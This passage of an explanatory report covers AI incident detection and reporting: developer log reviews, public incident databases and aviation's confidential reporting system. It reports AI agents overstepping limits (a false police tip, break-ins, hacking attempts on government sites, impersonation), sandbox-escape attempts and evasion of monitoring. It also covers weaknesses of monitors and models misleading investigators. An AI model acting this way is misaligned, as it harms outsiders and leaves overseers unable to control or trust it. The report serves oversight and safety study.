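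Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. The company had forbidden the model to sign in to websites, open accounts, give personal details, buy things or send anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the Anthropic statement quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

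Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. Hoefer argues that a case like this involves several different time periods, and measuring them separately does help. A strict deadline for notifying the police after discovery could have saved at most nine days, and only better detection could have removed the other 72.

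The police couldn't have detected the incident themselves. Their spam filter kept the message from reaching a homicide detective, which prevented most of the potential harm, but it didn't alert anyone to an incident. The department learned that an AI model had written the message only when Anthropic contacted them.

The case also shows why screening text is a poor way to monitor agents. The tip was polite and contained nothing dangerous, but it was harmful because it was false and went to a real police department. A monitor that recorded every form an agent submitted to a live website would have been more likely to find it than one that looked for alarming words.

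Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Access is to stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". A developer can do this with its own tests, though the tests become somewhat less realistic. It would be much harder with a product that customers bought because it can use the web.

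### The log reviews of autumn 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI had been searching their records for weeks by the time the false tip came to light. Anthropic had wanted to disclose its break-ins quickly, so it relied on an AI agent for its first scan. The scan missed a batch that contained the fourth break-in. Anthropic found that batch only while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator it had asked to investigate. By then the January break-in had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

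The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and no other case as severe.

That result is reassuring about break-ins, because the method found the ones Anthropic already knew about, but it is less informative about other failures. Anthropic announced the result on 9 September and discovered the false tip 19 days later. Anthropic considers the tip and the other cases it disclosed in October much less severe than the break-ins, so the later discovery does not contradict the result. But a search tends to find the kind of event its designers had in mind. Using Claude to review Claude is also risky, because the reviewer may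 make the same errors of judgement as the model under review, though the alternative was to ask people to read 9.2 million transcripts.

OpenAI's review was slower. According to Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, the company was still trying to establish everything its agents had done two months after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On 25 September it said that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, but declined to say when the agents had posted them or whether the images identified real people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of agents' internet use during training and evaluation.

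OpenAI disclosed on the same day that its agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used the regulator's credentials or reached anything that wasn't public. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, reported that the research lab Transluce had meanwhile studied data on the open web and found a crude attempt to hack a Department of Education website by agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems.

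Transluce also found unexpected activity on the websites of other federal agencies and several states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Detection from outside generally has this weakness, because traces on the web can show that an agent misbehaved, while the evidence of whose agent it was may exist only in a developer's logs.

The next day, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported the largest number for the news site Axios, writing that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. Her unnamed sources were describing a broad mixture of events in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had tried, not always successfully, to get round guardrails, escape from sandboxes (closed testing environments), set up message boards, hijack websites and avoid monitoring. Some of the events took place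 in real use and others in internal tests, including tests in which the company was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most were not known to have done any harm outside the company.

In the terms used here, many of the tens of thousands would be near misses, or flaws that testers had looked for. Anthropic found only four serious break-ins in 481 million transcripts in the same month, partly because its threshold was far higher.

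Mills's sources also pointed out that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many cases. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. But Anthropic designed those tests so that the model couldn't complete the task without escaping, and the rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower.

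Most of the events the two companies disclosed happened during training or evaluation. Serious events went unnoticed for months even though detection is easier in these settings, where the developer runs the test, keeps the transcripts and seldom has to worry about a customer's privacy.

### False alarms, privacy and missing logs

Detection becomes harder once customers are using a model, partly because of the number of conversations. Suppose the recipe assistant has a million conversations a week and a filter wrongly flags one in a thousand. The supermarket's staff will have to read a thousand false alarms each week to find perhaps two real problems. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it might also miss the real problems. In the Microsoft study, 11.0% of the AI incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. Chen and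 colleagues found that these alarms delayed work on genuine incidents. Reports from people were more reliable, with a false alarm rate of 6.6% for AI services.

Monitoring also intrudes on people's privacy. To find the forgotten allergies, the supermarket's analyst has to read what shoppers said about their health, and may also see mentions of divorces, debts and dinner guests. The supermarket can remove names from the logs or keep only totals, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Removing more detail makes the logs safer to keep but also makes it harder to work out what went wrong.

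The simplest way to protect privacy is to delete logs quickly, but this would also delete the evidence of incidents that are discovered late, like those described above. If Anthropic had kept its test transcripts for only 30 days, the record of the false tip would have disappeared on 17 August, six weeks before the company found it, and there would have been no transcript of the January break-in to find in August. A deployer could delete most conversations early and keep only those that a filter had flagged, but it would then lose the conversations in which nobody had yet recognised a problem, including all those with a satay recipe. It might be better to keep a record of an agent's actions for longer, without the surrounding conversation. Such a record would usually reveal less about the user, and it would have been enough to show that a model had sent a form to the police.

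Even complete logs may cover only part of an event. Suppose the supermarket's assistant passes an order to a delivery company's agent, which swaps the almond butter for peanut butter. The order looks sensible in the supermarket's log, as does the substitution in the delivery company's. The companies would have to compare records to see that the customer had mentioned an allergy and then received peanuts. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not be good enough to trace events like this, and that deployers may not be able to monitor everything a user gives the model to read.

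### Open-weight models and agents

If the supermarket downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, it can still monitor the assistant, but the developer receives no conversations to screen or logs to search. If someone does the same at home, the person using the model may be the only one monitoring it.

Matias and Zhang consider this gap more urgent than the break-ins at the large developers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. A developer whose model powered such a worm would have no logs of the attack. The owners of the infected machines would probably be the first to notice.

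Matias and Zhang's memo responds to New York's RAISE Act, which covers models based largely on the computing power and money used to train them. They argue that this approach cannot account for agents, and they would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. By their account, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

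There is a good case for these criteria, since a less capable model with access to a company's bank account can do more damage than a more capable one that only answers questions. But they would be harder to apply than a threshold based on computing power. Before releasing a model, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it used, and that amount doesn't change afterwards. A deployer can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon, so a regulator would have to keep checking which systems had become risky enough to cover.

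Matias and Zhang also propose extending incident reporting along the whole deployment supply chain. For an open-weight recipe assistant, the duty to report would then fall on the supermarket, which has the conversations, as well as on the developer, which does not. This could work for businesses with customers and a reputation to protect. It would do little about someone who releases a worm on purpose, since that person has strong reasons not to report it. Those reports would have to come from the victims and the security firms that help them.

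Reporting also has to be cheap enough that small companies will do it. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend shared infrastructure to lower the cost, along with strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also believe that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way yet to minimise the problem. This warning applies to every detection method that relies on a model's own account of its behaviour.

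## Public databases of AI incidents

Outsiders can't search a company's logs, so people who want to learn from past AI failures rely mainly on public databases compiled from news stories, court filings and company statements. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which went online in November 2020. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes its intended users. A product manager planning a video service for children could read about inappropriate videos that YouTube Kids recommended. A risk officer at a social network could read that police arrested a user after software translated a "good morning" post as "attack them".

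### From a news story to a record

Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database. Its editors distinguish between a report, which is a single source such as an article or court filing, and an incident, which is their own short summary of an event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to search the existing incidents before they create a new one. A later article, lawsuit or official investigation about a known event becomes another report under the same incident number.

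If the event seems new, the editor must decide whether something specific happened, whether it did harm or nearly did, whether the harm depended on an AI system, and whether the evidence is good enough. The AI requirement excludes many stories that merely involve AI companies. For example, it excludes a leak of employees' data from an AI training programme if the cause was badly set access controls rather than the AI.

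The database's editors count an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. They record a case in which a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not one in which the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. This saves them from recording every time a safeguard works, but the database can't show which safeguards are relied on most.

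Editors normally exclude errors that stay inside a test but accept those that affect outsiders. Incident 1828, for example, concerns AI agents that the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating in October 2026. The agents tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff.

In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated errors. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an editor would fill in the main fields of the incident record roughly as follows.

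| Field | What the editor enters | The bankruptcy motion |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A cautious statement of what happened | The firm "reportedly" filed a motion containing AI-generated errors |
| Date | When the event happened, or the best available substitute | 9 April 2026, the filing date |
| Description | About 500 characters on the event, the AI's role and the harm | The errors and the trouble they caused |
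| Developer | Who built the AI | A company only if a source names it |
| Deployer | Who used the AI | Sullivan & Cromwell; law firms |
| Harmed or nearly harmed parties | Who suffered, or nearly did | The parties to the case |
| Implicated systems | The product or model and its general type | AI-assisted legal drafting systems, plus the product if known |
| Editor's note | An optional explanation of a difficult decision | Blank unless something needs explaining |

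Many AI incidents have no obvious date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when officials began using the algorithm. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many of the children went into foster care.

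Editors don't have to prove an allegation before they record it, so record titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly". A record is good evidence that somebody published an allegation, but weaker evidence that the AI was at fault.

The AI Incident Database has grown quickly. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in March 2025. By mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's home page was 1828. The true total may be slightly lower because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 148 new incident numbers between May and July, up from the 108 Atherton had reported for November to January. Editors added about 210 more in the following three and a half months.

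### Issues and variants

By 2022 the editors had a backlog of submissions that described a danger but no event. McGregor and colleagues created the category of "issues" for these. They took the idea from computer security, where engineers fix a known vulnerability in a web server without waiting for someone to exploit it. A study showing that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack is an issue. So is the recipe assistant's failure to remember allergies, until it harms someone or nearly does. Paeth and colleagues planned to align the category with what the OECD calls "hazards".

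McGregor and colleagues propose filing repeats of a known incident as "variants" of it. This is especially useful for generative models, which can repeat one failure for as long as people use them. If the supermarket's assistant wrote ten million recipes a month and one in 100,000 were dangerous, it would produce 100 dangerous recipes a month, almost as many as the incidents the editors added between November 2025 and January 2026.

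Adding a variant to the original record takes an editor much less work than creating a new incident record. McGregor and colleagues also proposed a numbering scheme, in which AIID:2000.37 would mean variant 37 of incident 2000 in the AI Incident Database. A national database could use its own prefix, so researchers could refer to records from several countries without confusing them.

Editors now normally accept a variant only if it involves the same AI system. If the system behind one of two similar events is unknown, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the events as "related incidents". They also allow a separate record when merging two events would hide differences between the people, places or official responses involved. The batch from May to July 2026 included at least nine separate incidents about AI-generated errors in legal cases. Separate records make sense for different lawyers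 in different courts, but readers often can't tell how many of the errors came from the same underlying model.

### The other collections

At the start of December 2026, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database, mostly because it uses software to process news reports. The monitor takes articles from Event Registry and groups those that cover the same event. AI then sorts each event into one of five categories: incident, hazard, complementary information (such as a response to an earlier incident), beneficial use or unrelated. Each label comes with an AI-generated explanation.

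The number is less alarming than it looks because the OECD monitor uses "hazard" broadly. In November 2026 it labelled a story about export controls on AI chips as a hazard because somebody might evade the controls and misuse the chips, although no AI system had malfunctioned. A human editor would probably have rejected the story, or filed it as an issue at most. Automatic reading is better suited to finding candidates quickly than to deciding which of them matter.

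AIAAIC began as a list kept by Charlie Pownall, one of several people McGregor credits with already collecting AI failures in 2020. Like the AI Incident Database, it accepts submissions from the public and draws mainly on news and trade media. Its scope is wider in that it includes controversies, as well as algorithms and automation that may not count as AI. Including controversies makes it useful for studying public disputes over systems that nobody has yet shown to be harmful. Richards and colleagues used the AI Incident Database instead for their study because its data were better structured for analysis.

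The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs the AI Incident Tracker, which classifies incidents already collected in the AI Incident Database. It uses a tool that *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented as a proof of concept. A large language model reads the reports and labels each incident by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and risk level under the EU AI Act. According to the tracker, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

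These labels, which would take human annotators a long time to produce, let researchers search the whole database by type of failure. Their accuracy is less certain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared language models' ratings with the consensus of human experts on ten incidents, to prepare for a larger test.

| Collection | How it works | Latest size |
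|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors review submissions and news | Incident numbers up to 1828 (mid-November 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Software reads, groups and labels news | About 19,565 incidents and hazards (early December 2026) |
| AIAAIC | People submit public reports | Hundreds of incidents (2025) |
| MIT tracker | A language model classifies the AI Incident Database's records | No records of its own |

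### Classifying causes and harms

Researchers have developed several taxonomies for these records. The taxonomies differ mainly in whether they classify incidents by cause or by the harm done.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong, and mark each answer as "known" or "potential". MIT's simpler causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the incident, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

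The harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as an injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. MIT's domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Sidhu and colleagues group it with the schemes that classify harm, but some of its categories, including "lack of capability or robustness", are causes rather than harms.

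The shopper who went to hospital after the assistant forgot about a peanut allergy would fit into the four schemes like this:

| Scheme | Classifies | The peanut allergy |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Cause | Goal: recommending recipes. Method: a language model. Potential failure: losing track of earlier text |
| MIT causal | Cause | An AI, unintentionally, after deployment |
| CSET | Harm | Tangible harm to physical health |
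| MIT domain | Mostly harm | Lack of capability or robustness, or perhaps overreliance and unsafe use |

An engineer would learn most from the GMF entry, while a health regulator would be more interested in CSET's. Sidhu and colleagues argue that multiple taxonomies are less of a problem than multiple legal definitions, because a database can use all the taxonomies at once.

Each scheme has weaknesses. GMF assumes a technical failure, so it doesn't suit a deepfake scam in which the video generator worked as the scammer intended. Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate disagreement between CSET's annotators, partly because people from different backgrounds see harm differently. Intangible harm is especially difficult to classify because annotators often can't tell whether it occurred or was only possible.

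Human annotation is also slow. In 2024, when the database held more than 750 incidents, annotators had applied CSET's scheme to 214 and GMF to 188. Sidhu and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that none of the taxonomies the database hosts had covered all its incidents. The MIT tracker covers them all, but it uses a language model instead of people to classify them.

### Matching reports to incidents automatically

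Editors also match each new report to the right incident by hand, which is slow. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could suggest the match. They used an October 2024 copy of the database, which contained 815 incidents and 3,805 reports after they removed the issues. In one incident, a robot at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline mentioned 54 workers being treated, while a different headline mentioned 24 being sent to hospital, and the software had to match both reports to the same incident.

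The best-performing method used a sentence transformer, a model that converts text into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning. The software produced a vector for each report and each incident from its title and description. It then ranked the incidents by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and the report's, which is closer to 1 when the texts are more similar. The researchers trained models on 75% of the reports, used 12.5% for validation and tested them on the remaining 475.

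They compared this with BM25, an older method based on shared words, and with cross-encoders, which process a report and an incident together. They also tried BM25 with added search queries written by a language model.

| Method | Right incident in top 3 | In top 5 | In top 10 | Mean reciprocal rank (top 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.4% | 62.3% | 66.6% | 0.526 |
| BM25 with generated queries | 70.4% | 74.5% | 79.0% | 0.637 |
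| Better of two cross-encoders | 66.6% | 74.4% | 83.7% | 0.554 |
| Best sentence transformer, title only | 77.2% | 80.8% | 85.5% | 0.707 |
| Best sentence transformer, title and description | 98.2% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 0.963 |

The mean reciprocal rank is the average of the reports' scores, where a report scores 1 if the right incident comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and 0 if lower. An average of 0.963 means the right incident nearly always came first. An editor could check a list of three in under a minute, so even an imperfect ranking would save a lot of searching.

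However, the test was easier than an editor's job. Every report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the software never had to recognise a new event. Editors had also written the incident descriptions from the reports, presumably including some of those in the test, which would make the descriptions and reports more alike. Results were less steady when Russo and colleagues added training data in chronological order. Top-three accuracy rose from 92.1% with 571 reports to 95.3% with 2,855, but fell to 88.3% in between.

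A bigger limitation for foundation models is that the software looks for the same event rather than the same cause. It would be unlikely to connect the forgetful recipe assistant with the meal planner built on the same model, because articles about them would name different companies and victims.

### What the press leaves out

A public database has the same gaps as its sources. Richards and colleagues note that journalists favour surprising or controversial events and that almost all reports in the AI Incident Database are in English. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries and prominent companies are probably overrepresented, while harms inside private organisations or in routine administration may be missing.

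The editors' interests also affect which incidents get added. While looking into AI-generated media around Kosovo's 2026 election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The search preserved cases that the international press had largely ignored. But the figures don't show that Kosovo had a tenth of the world's AI incidents, since other small countries may have just as many that nobody has looked for.

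The number of reports attached to an incident is a poor guide to its importance. McGregor originally expected it to indicate public interest, but Richards and colleagues found that a single submitter often added many of an incident's reports. One submitter said they stopped when new articles had nothing interesting to add or when they ran out of time. Abraham, Chen and colleagues caution in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that incident counts alone can't measure risk.

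For engineers, the lack of technical detail is a more serious problem. A news story may report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without mentioning the model's version, its instructions or the preceding conversation. One exception is the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. Richards and colleagues describe a study of it that identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the organisation's culture. The study could draw on public reports by official investigators, which don't exist for most AI incidents.

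As Paeth and colleagues point out, some facts about incidents are missing because companies keep them private, and others because the logs never captured them or no longer exist. Mandatory reporting would help with the facts companies keep private, but it couldn't recover conversations they never saved.

### Who responds when an incident becomes public

The database's editors hoped that companies would fill some of these gaps, and in 2023 they began tagging official responses from developers and deployers. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports tagged as responses by March 2025, which covered 48 incidents. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist and sexist messages within 24 hours of its release. None of the five contained enough technical detail to help another developer avoid the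 same mistake, and companies do not appear to have submitted any of them directly.

The other tagged reports were mostly reactions from victims, campaigners and politicians, or comments that journalists and regulators had obtained from the companies. In those comments, the companies often blamed someone else. For example, when a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could adjust it themselves.

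Richards and colleagues found that incidents were less likely to have responses when it was clear which company was responsible. Incidents in which the same organisation had developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Those in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the people responding were usually demanding action rather than accepting blame. Only 48 incidents had responses, so a few tagging decisions could change the 33% and 29% figures considerably.

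Companies' responses also seemed to depend on who was harmed. When Tay offended people, Microsoft responded with a blog post, but after another of its AI systems harmed an organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month. Companies also gave more substantial answers when a regulator or court could compel them to respond. These comparisons cover only a handful of cases, so they are best treated as hypotheses.

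When a business had deployed a language model built by a large technology company, Richards and colleagues found no response from the developer. This is the most worrying finding for foundation models, because the developer may be the only company that can fix the flaw. The supermarket's recipe assistant was deployed under the same arrangement.

### Why incomplete records are still useful

Defenders of the databases can reply that a record can help prevent the next failure even if it doesn't explain the last one. A supermarket that had read about earlier chatbots giving dangerous advice would at least know to test how its assistant handles allergies. McGregor originally argued that a company can no longer claim ignorance of bad outcomes once someone has listed them. Richards and colleagues also cite a study of an undergraduate machine-learning course that used the database. The study found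 that students came to understand AI harms better and to see them as more urgent.

Publicity can also lead to action where technical information is lacking. In 2023, fake nude images of female students made with AI circulated at a high school in New Jersey. The police recovered no images, and nobody publicly identified the tool's developer. Parents still organised, and the school promised to teach pupils about the misuse of AI. One student campaigned in Washington with her mother. State politicians committed to drafting new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on intimate deepfakes. Families and the press, not the database, created the pressure, but the database's 21 tagged responses show who acted and in what order.

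This reply defends the databases well as collections of examples, but less convincingly as sources of statistics. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI-related incidents in the database rose 50% a year between 2022 and 2024. The figure drew attention to a real problem, but readers could easily mistake it for the growth of harm itself, when part of the rise may reflect more press coverage and more work by the editors.

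### What records of foundation models should contain

The existing fields would need several additions to help people trace failures to a foundation model. The most basic is the model's exact version. Editors can already name a product or model under "implicated systems", but the version has no separate field, and Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name. If a deployer doesn't know which version it was using, the exact time of the incident would be almost as useful, because the developer could use it to look up the version.

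Incident records already have a field for the deployer, but several other organizations are often involved in providing a foundation model. If a cloud company hosted the recipe assistant's model and a contractor had fine-tuned it, the record should name them too, because either might have introduced the flaw or hold the logs needed to find it.

For agents, a record should also list the tools the system could use and the actions it could take without human approval. In May 2026, according to one of the new records, a user of the social network X sent a prompt in Morse code that got a trading bot linked to the Grok model to transfer $200,000 in tokens. The same prompt would have done little damage if sent to a chatbot that couldn't move money. Atherton and McGregor already tell editors to describe the authority an agent exercised, such as deleting files or changing an account. Separate fields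 for tools, permissions and spending limits would let researchers find every recorded case in which an agent could make payments without approval.

Records that involve the same model should also link to one another, even when the products and harms differ. The database's pages for individual products and models partly do this, but only if a source has named the model. An automatic link should mean only that two incidents share a model. The recipe assistant might have failed because of the model's memory, and another product built on it because of its own bad instructions. Investigators would need to establish a common cause before editors treated the incidents as one problem.

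Many of these facts can come only from the companies involved. Epoch AI described the agents that had attacked its website but didn't name the models, because it hadn't verified which ones were involved. The models' developers, or the firm running the evaluation, could confirm the versions and say whether the same behaviour had appeared elsewhere. Editors would have to make clear which facts came from a company and which from independent sources, perhaps by extending GMF's labels for known and potential causes.

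Companies would also have to supply the information in a consistent form. McGregor's slides for a NIST workshop, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), list common data fields and naming among the topics for NIST to work on. Companies volunteered only five of the 163 responses that Richards and colleagues examined, so better forms alone won't be enough. Developers are unlikely to supply much more unless the law requires it or they can report a failure without risking blame.

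## Confidential voluntary reporting and the aviation example

American aviation has spent fifty years getting people to report their own mistakes. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others describe what went wrong to an agency that has no power to punish them. Several proposals for AI incident reporting are modeled on ASRS.

### The crash of TWA Flight 514

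On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Hooey (2021) recounts in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the pilots reported the incident to their company. The warning reached other United pilots, but the industry had no system for passing it to TWA pilots.

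The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Because the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, it soon decided that people would report more if another organisation received the reports. In August it signed an agreement with NASA, which opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976. The FAA still pays for the system.

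### What happens to a report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes an incident he reported. He had flown through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. No harm resulted, but the same confusion could have killed someone on a busier day.

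A pilot who made that mistake today would fill in a NASA form, online or on paper. A strip at the top has fields for a name, address and telephone numbers. The rest covers the aircraft, the weather and the flight, with space to describe what happened. Pilots are instructed to give the type of aircraft, such as a Boeing 737, but not the registration or flight number.

Two analysts screen each report within three days. According to Hooey, the senior analysts are qualified pilots, controllers, dispatchers or mechanics, each with more than 30 years' experience. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. NASA leaves the names in these reports, so the form warns people not to use it to report crimes or accidents.

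If the analysts see an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to whoever can deal with it, but NASA can't order anyone to act. For example, if several pilots misheard the same instruction near the same airport, NASA could alert the FAA, which would decide whether to change the wording.

The analysts then look for other reports of the same event, which may include one from the controller, and can telephone the pilot with questions. NASA stamps the identification strip with the date and posts it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Until then, NASA knows who sent the report and keeps that confidential, but afterwards the report is effectively anonymous. The analysts also delete the names of people and companies from the report and make the date and time less precise.

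Finally, they code the event by type and cause. NASA puts a selection of reports in a public database and prints extracts from some in *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter. A pilot at another airline can then read about the misheard clearance without knowing who misheard it.

### The terms of the immunity

In Advisory Circular 00-46F, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA makes two promises to people who report. One is that it will not ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. A federal regulation also prohibits this.

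The other promise applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, perhaps from a controller who saw the plane on radar. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
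- No FAA enforcement action has found that the pilot committed a violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip is the proof. A pilot who thinks a controller may have noticed a mistake therefore has a strong reason to report it quickly, while the details are fresh.

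The immunity doesn't protect a pilot from an employer or a lawsuit, and most air traffic controllers come under a separate programme. It also depends partly on FAA policy. The ban on using reports is in a regulation, but the waiver of penalties is in an advisory circular, which the FAA describes as guidance without the force of law.

### What fifty years of reports have produced

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, fewer than the usual 10,000 or more a month. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half. Flight attendants sent 1,302 and mechanics sent 260. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures.

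The reports have also changed how crews work. NASA credits ASRS with a key part in the development, around 1979, of crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and to question each other's decisions. ASRS also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and other distractions at critical stages of a flight. More recently, airlines renamed the pilot who isn't at the controls from "pilot not flying", which made the job sound idle, to "pilot monitoring".

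It is hard to say how many lives the reporting system has saved. Even in an anniversary issue of its own newsletter, NASA acknowledged that nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen. The volume of reports is better evidence of people's trust in the system than of lives saved. In 2021, the FAA stated that nobody's confidentiality had been breached since NASA took over the system.

Trust in ASRS seems to come from several features that support each other. The recipient of the reports has no power to punish and no commercial interest in the outcome. The reporter gets something valuable in return. Unions and companies supported ASRS from its early days, and people from across aviation sit on a committee that advises NASA. No one has tested these features separately, so it is unclear whether the system would work with only some of them.

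Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programmes for different groups of employees. One of them, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), operates inside individual companies and is open only to their employees. These programmes forward their reports to ASRS, so a pilot's account can help the airline fix its own procedures and still reach the rest of the industry.

Manufacturers can also report their own apparent rule violations directly to the FAA, which then knows who they are, under its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016). AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*, which discusses a similar FAA programme, warns that the agency can refuse leniency and shut a company down if the disclosure raises doubts about the company's competence.

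### Why most railways stayed out

The railways copied ASRS with much less success. In 2007 the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) launched the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, or C3RS. NASA has received the reports since 2010, and workers who submit them are protected from punishment. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) that only 23 of nearly 800 railways had joined by August 2022. These covered about 23% of eligible workers and included none of the seven largest freight railways.

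The most important difference is probably that a railway can keep its workers out of C3RS. Anyone can report to ASRS, whether or not their airline approves. Railway workers can use C3RS only if their employer has signed an agreement with the FRA and any relevant unions. The employer must also promise not to discipline workers for the close calls they report, provided they meet certain conditions. The ASRS waiver binds only the FAA, so it requires nothing of airlines, but C3RS requires a railway to give up some of its power over its staff.

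GAO asked 14 railways why they had not joined C3RS. Ten, including all seven of the largest, already had internal reporting systems. Six were concerned about the protection from discipline, and three of them mentioned that workers might report a mistake just to escape punishment. Five thought C3RS was too slow. NASA waits at least 30 days before sending a report to the railway, so that the worker who wrote it is harder to identify. Five doubted that the system was confidential. At a small railway with few incidents, people may be able to guess who was driving the train. One large railway also objected that the team reviewing its reports would include an FRA inspector. GAO did not choose the 14 railways at random, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how common each reason is among other railways.

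ASAP reports go on to ASRS automatically, which is a good answer to the complaint about duplicate systems, but aviation offers no equally good answer to the complaint about small railways.

Seven of the eight participating railways that GAO interviewed said C3RS had revealed safety problems or helped them correct some. One freight railway learned from the reports that trains were breaking a temporary speed limit, and it took steps to prevent this from recurring. But several participants received too few reports to find any pattern, and some reports were nearly useless, such as one that read only "I was speeding". NASA needed to call back about 73% of reporters for more detail, and it succeeded with 60% of those.

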